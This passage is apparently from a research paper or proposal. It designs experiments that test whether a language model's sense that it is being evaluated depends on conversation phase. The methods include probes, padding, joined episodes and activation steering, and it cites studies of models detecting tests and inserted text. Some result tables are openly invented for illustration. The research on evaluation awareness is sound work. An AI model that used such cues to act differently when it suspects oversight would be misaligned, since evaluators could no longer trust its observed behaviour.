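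The context label records where a task came from, but every episode is part of an experiment, so a model that always answered "test" would be right in a sense. The experiment measures how the model responds to cues, not whether its conclusion is correct. As a check, the researcher can tell the model in some extra episodes that it is being evaluated, which should raise the evaluation score.

The model under study should write all of the assistant's turns. If the test episodes came from one model and the real ones from another, a probe could tell them apart by detecting which model wrote them. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts that the same six models had produced. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and all six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The effect remained when the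 judging model regenerated up to nine of the last messages.

The researcher then trains two linear probes, one for context and one for phase. To check whether the probes depend on surface features such as length and layout, the researcher trains them on the 500-token episodes and tests them on the 4,000-token ones, then does the reverse, and repeats this with the two formats. All versions of a task must stay on the same side of each train-test split, and the researcher should report average scores along with the AUROC.

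Fifty tasks of each origin is a small sample for judging the evaluation probe itself. A useless probe would often score anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61 by chance. Comparisons between phases are more precise, because each task serves as its own control.

### Padding and joined episodes

A researcher can change the elapsed position without changing the phase by inserting padding before the user's request, for example 3,500 tokens of unrelated reference material. The padding should be the same for both contexts and come in several kinds, such as a manual, a log and a story, because any one kind might look like test material.

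A joined episode places one finished episode directly before another, with no marker between them. At the boundary, the phase returns to the opening while the elapsed position keeps rising. A probe's prediction should therefore return to the opening phase if the probe tracks phase, but not if it only tracks token count. The researcher would join episodes in all four orders (real to real, real to test, test to real, and test to test), since going from a real task to a test differs from going from one real task to another.

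Together, these edits separate three things that normally coincide at the start of a test.

| Kind of opening | Phase | Elapsed position | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Opening | Low | None |
| Padded | Opening | High | None |
| After a join | Opening | High | Present |

If the model's evaluation score is high because few tokens have passed, both padding and joining should lower it. If the score is high because there is no earlier conversation, only joining should lower it. If the score is high because of the opening phase itself, it should stay high in all three cases.

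### Changing one signal and measuring the other

Phase and the evaluation score could vary together in these episodes only because both respond to something else, such as the number of turns. An intervention is therefore necessary. Let μ_opening and μ_middle be the average hidden states for the two phases at the same length and in the same format. The researcher takes an episode in its middle phase and changes the hidden states at the tokens of one message:

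h′ = h − μ_middle + μ_opening

This is the kind of substitution that Gurnee and colleagues used on character counts.

If the researcher reads the evaluation probe at the edited tokens, its output can shift even if no later layer responds to the change. The residual stream carries the added vector, v = μ_opening − μ_middle, forward through the layers, which shifts the output of a linear probe with weights w by about w·v. Reading the probe at the tokens of a later, unedited message avoids this problem, because the change can reach those tokens only through attention.

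The researcher repeats the edit with random directions of the same size. The phase edit must also change something related to phase, for instance by making the model more likely to ask what the user wants. Otherwise, an unchanged evaluation score is uninformative. Editing one layer may have too little effect. In three of Nayan and colleagues' models, steering one layer changed AUROC on chat transcripts by at most 0.017, far less than steering three layers of Llama did.

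For the reverse test, the researcher changes the evaluation signal and reads the phase probe. The researcher could use the method of Donnelly and colleagues, who steered six layers of their model, which marks suspected tests with §. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the rate of § on a set of harmful requests from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.2 percent. The same model would be useful for the whole experiment, because § provides a label for each episode. However, it would be a poor choice for agent runs, since it used § in at most 6.3 percent of answers on two sets of agent tasks, even when told that it was being evaluated.

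The researcher should measure behaviour in several ways, such as by counting unprompted remarks about being tested, asking the model directly in a separate copy of the episode, and recording how it handles requests that it sometimes refuses. Results can differ between measures. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, running the audited model inside real coding software made audits look more realistic in side-by-side comparisons but hardly changed how often the model mentioned being tested. Direct questions should be tailored to each model, because a fixed set of questions lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 for some of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

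Earlier turns can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. *TurnWise* (2026) measures how much a conversation helps or harms a model's final reply by comparing it with the model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. A model that answers worse in the middle phase than in the opening may just be handling the conversation history badly. Researchers could measure this effect on harmless tasks, where a model has no obvious reason to behave differently in a test.

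### Three invented sets of results

The figures below are invented to show how to interpret the experiment's results. All rows except the one about answers are in standard deviations of the relevant probe's score.

| Invented result | Separate signals | Phase as a cue | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score, opening minus middle, at equal length | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rise in evaluation score after changing phase to "opening" | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
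| The same, with random directions | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same phase change when the prompt says that this is a test | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Extra answers of "test" after the phase change, in percentage points | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shift in phase score towards "opening" after raising the evaluation signal | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

In the first set, the model tracks phase but its evaluation score does not depend on it. This conclusion is justified only if both probes work on held-out lengths and formats and the phase edit changes the model's behaviour in some other way. Even then, phase could have a small effect on the score. If the within-task differences have a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 100 tasks gives a standard error of 0.1, so the experiment would probably miss effects below 0.2.

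In the second set, phase affects the evaluation score but not the other way round. The effect nearly disappears when the prompt gives the answer, which is expected if the model treats phase as one piece of evidence. That row is weaker support than the reverse test, because a model might add up its cues mechanically and keep responding to phase even after being told the answer.

The third set has effects in both directions, and they persist even when the prompt reveals the answer. A shared representation is the simplest explanation, but two separate signals that influence each other would produce the same results. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could look for one set of directions whose removal impairs both judgements, while removing random sets of the same size impairs neither.

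The results may not match any column. If padding lowers the evaluation score but changing the phase does not, the model is using elapsed position. That would support the idea that short episodes look like tests, but not the idea that phase makes an episode look like one. If changing the phase affects the score only in benchmark layout, the model may use phase as a cue only when the format already suggests a test.

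### How the design can fail

A model that notices an artificial join in an episode might suspect a test for that reason alone, which would raise its evaluation score at the boundary whatever the phase. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier messages and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions that contradicted its preferences and never denied writing its own text. In another experiment, evaluation software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed its answers about who had written the messages. To measure the effect of joining alone, a researcher can use a sham join, cutting an ordinary episode in two and rejoining it with the same software, so that any trace of the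 joining remains but the phase doesn't change.

The probes may learn to detect topic. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts and user prompts differed in topic, style and length. In the proposed experiment, test tasks might include more mathematics and user tasks more requests for advice. Matching the tasks by subject would help, as would testing the probes on subjects absent from their training data. A classifier that uses only the words of each episode should serve as a baseline for both probes, because words alone may also distinguish closings, which contain results and thanks, from openings.

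Steering may damage the model's fluency. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B, some combinations of layer and strength made it return empty responses, which they excluded from the averages. If a phase edit causes more empty responses on some kinds of task than on others, excluding those responses could create a difference between contexts or hide one. The researcher should report how many responses failed and check that the edited model still answers easy questions correctly.

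Finally, a model may represent a boundary without acting on it. In 32 to 40 percent of Wang and colleagues' trials with Claude Opus 4.5, the model either identified an inserted passage as foreign and still followed it, or returned to its own view without identifying the passage. A phase edit could similarly change the evaluation probe's output without changing any of the model's answers. This would show that the phase and evaluation signals are connected inside the model, but not that phase tracking contributes to situational awareness, which includes the ability to act on the information a model has.
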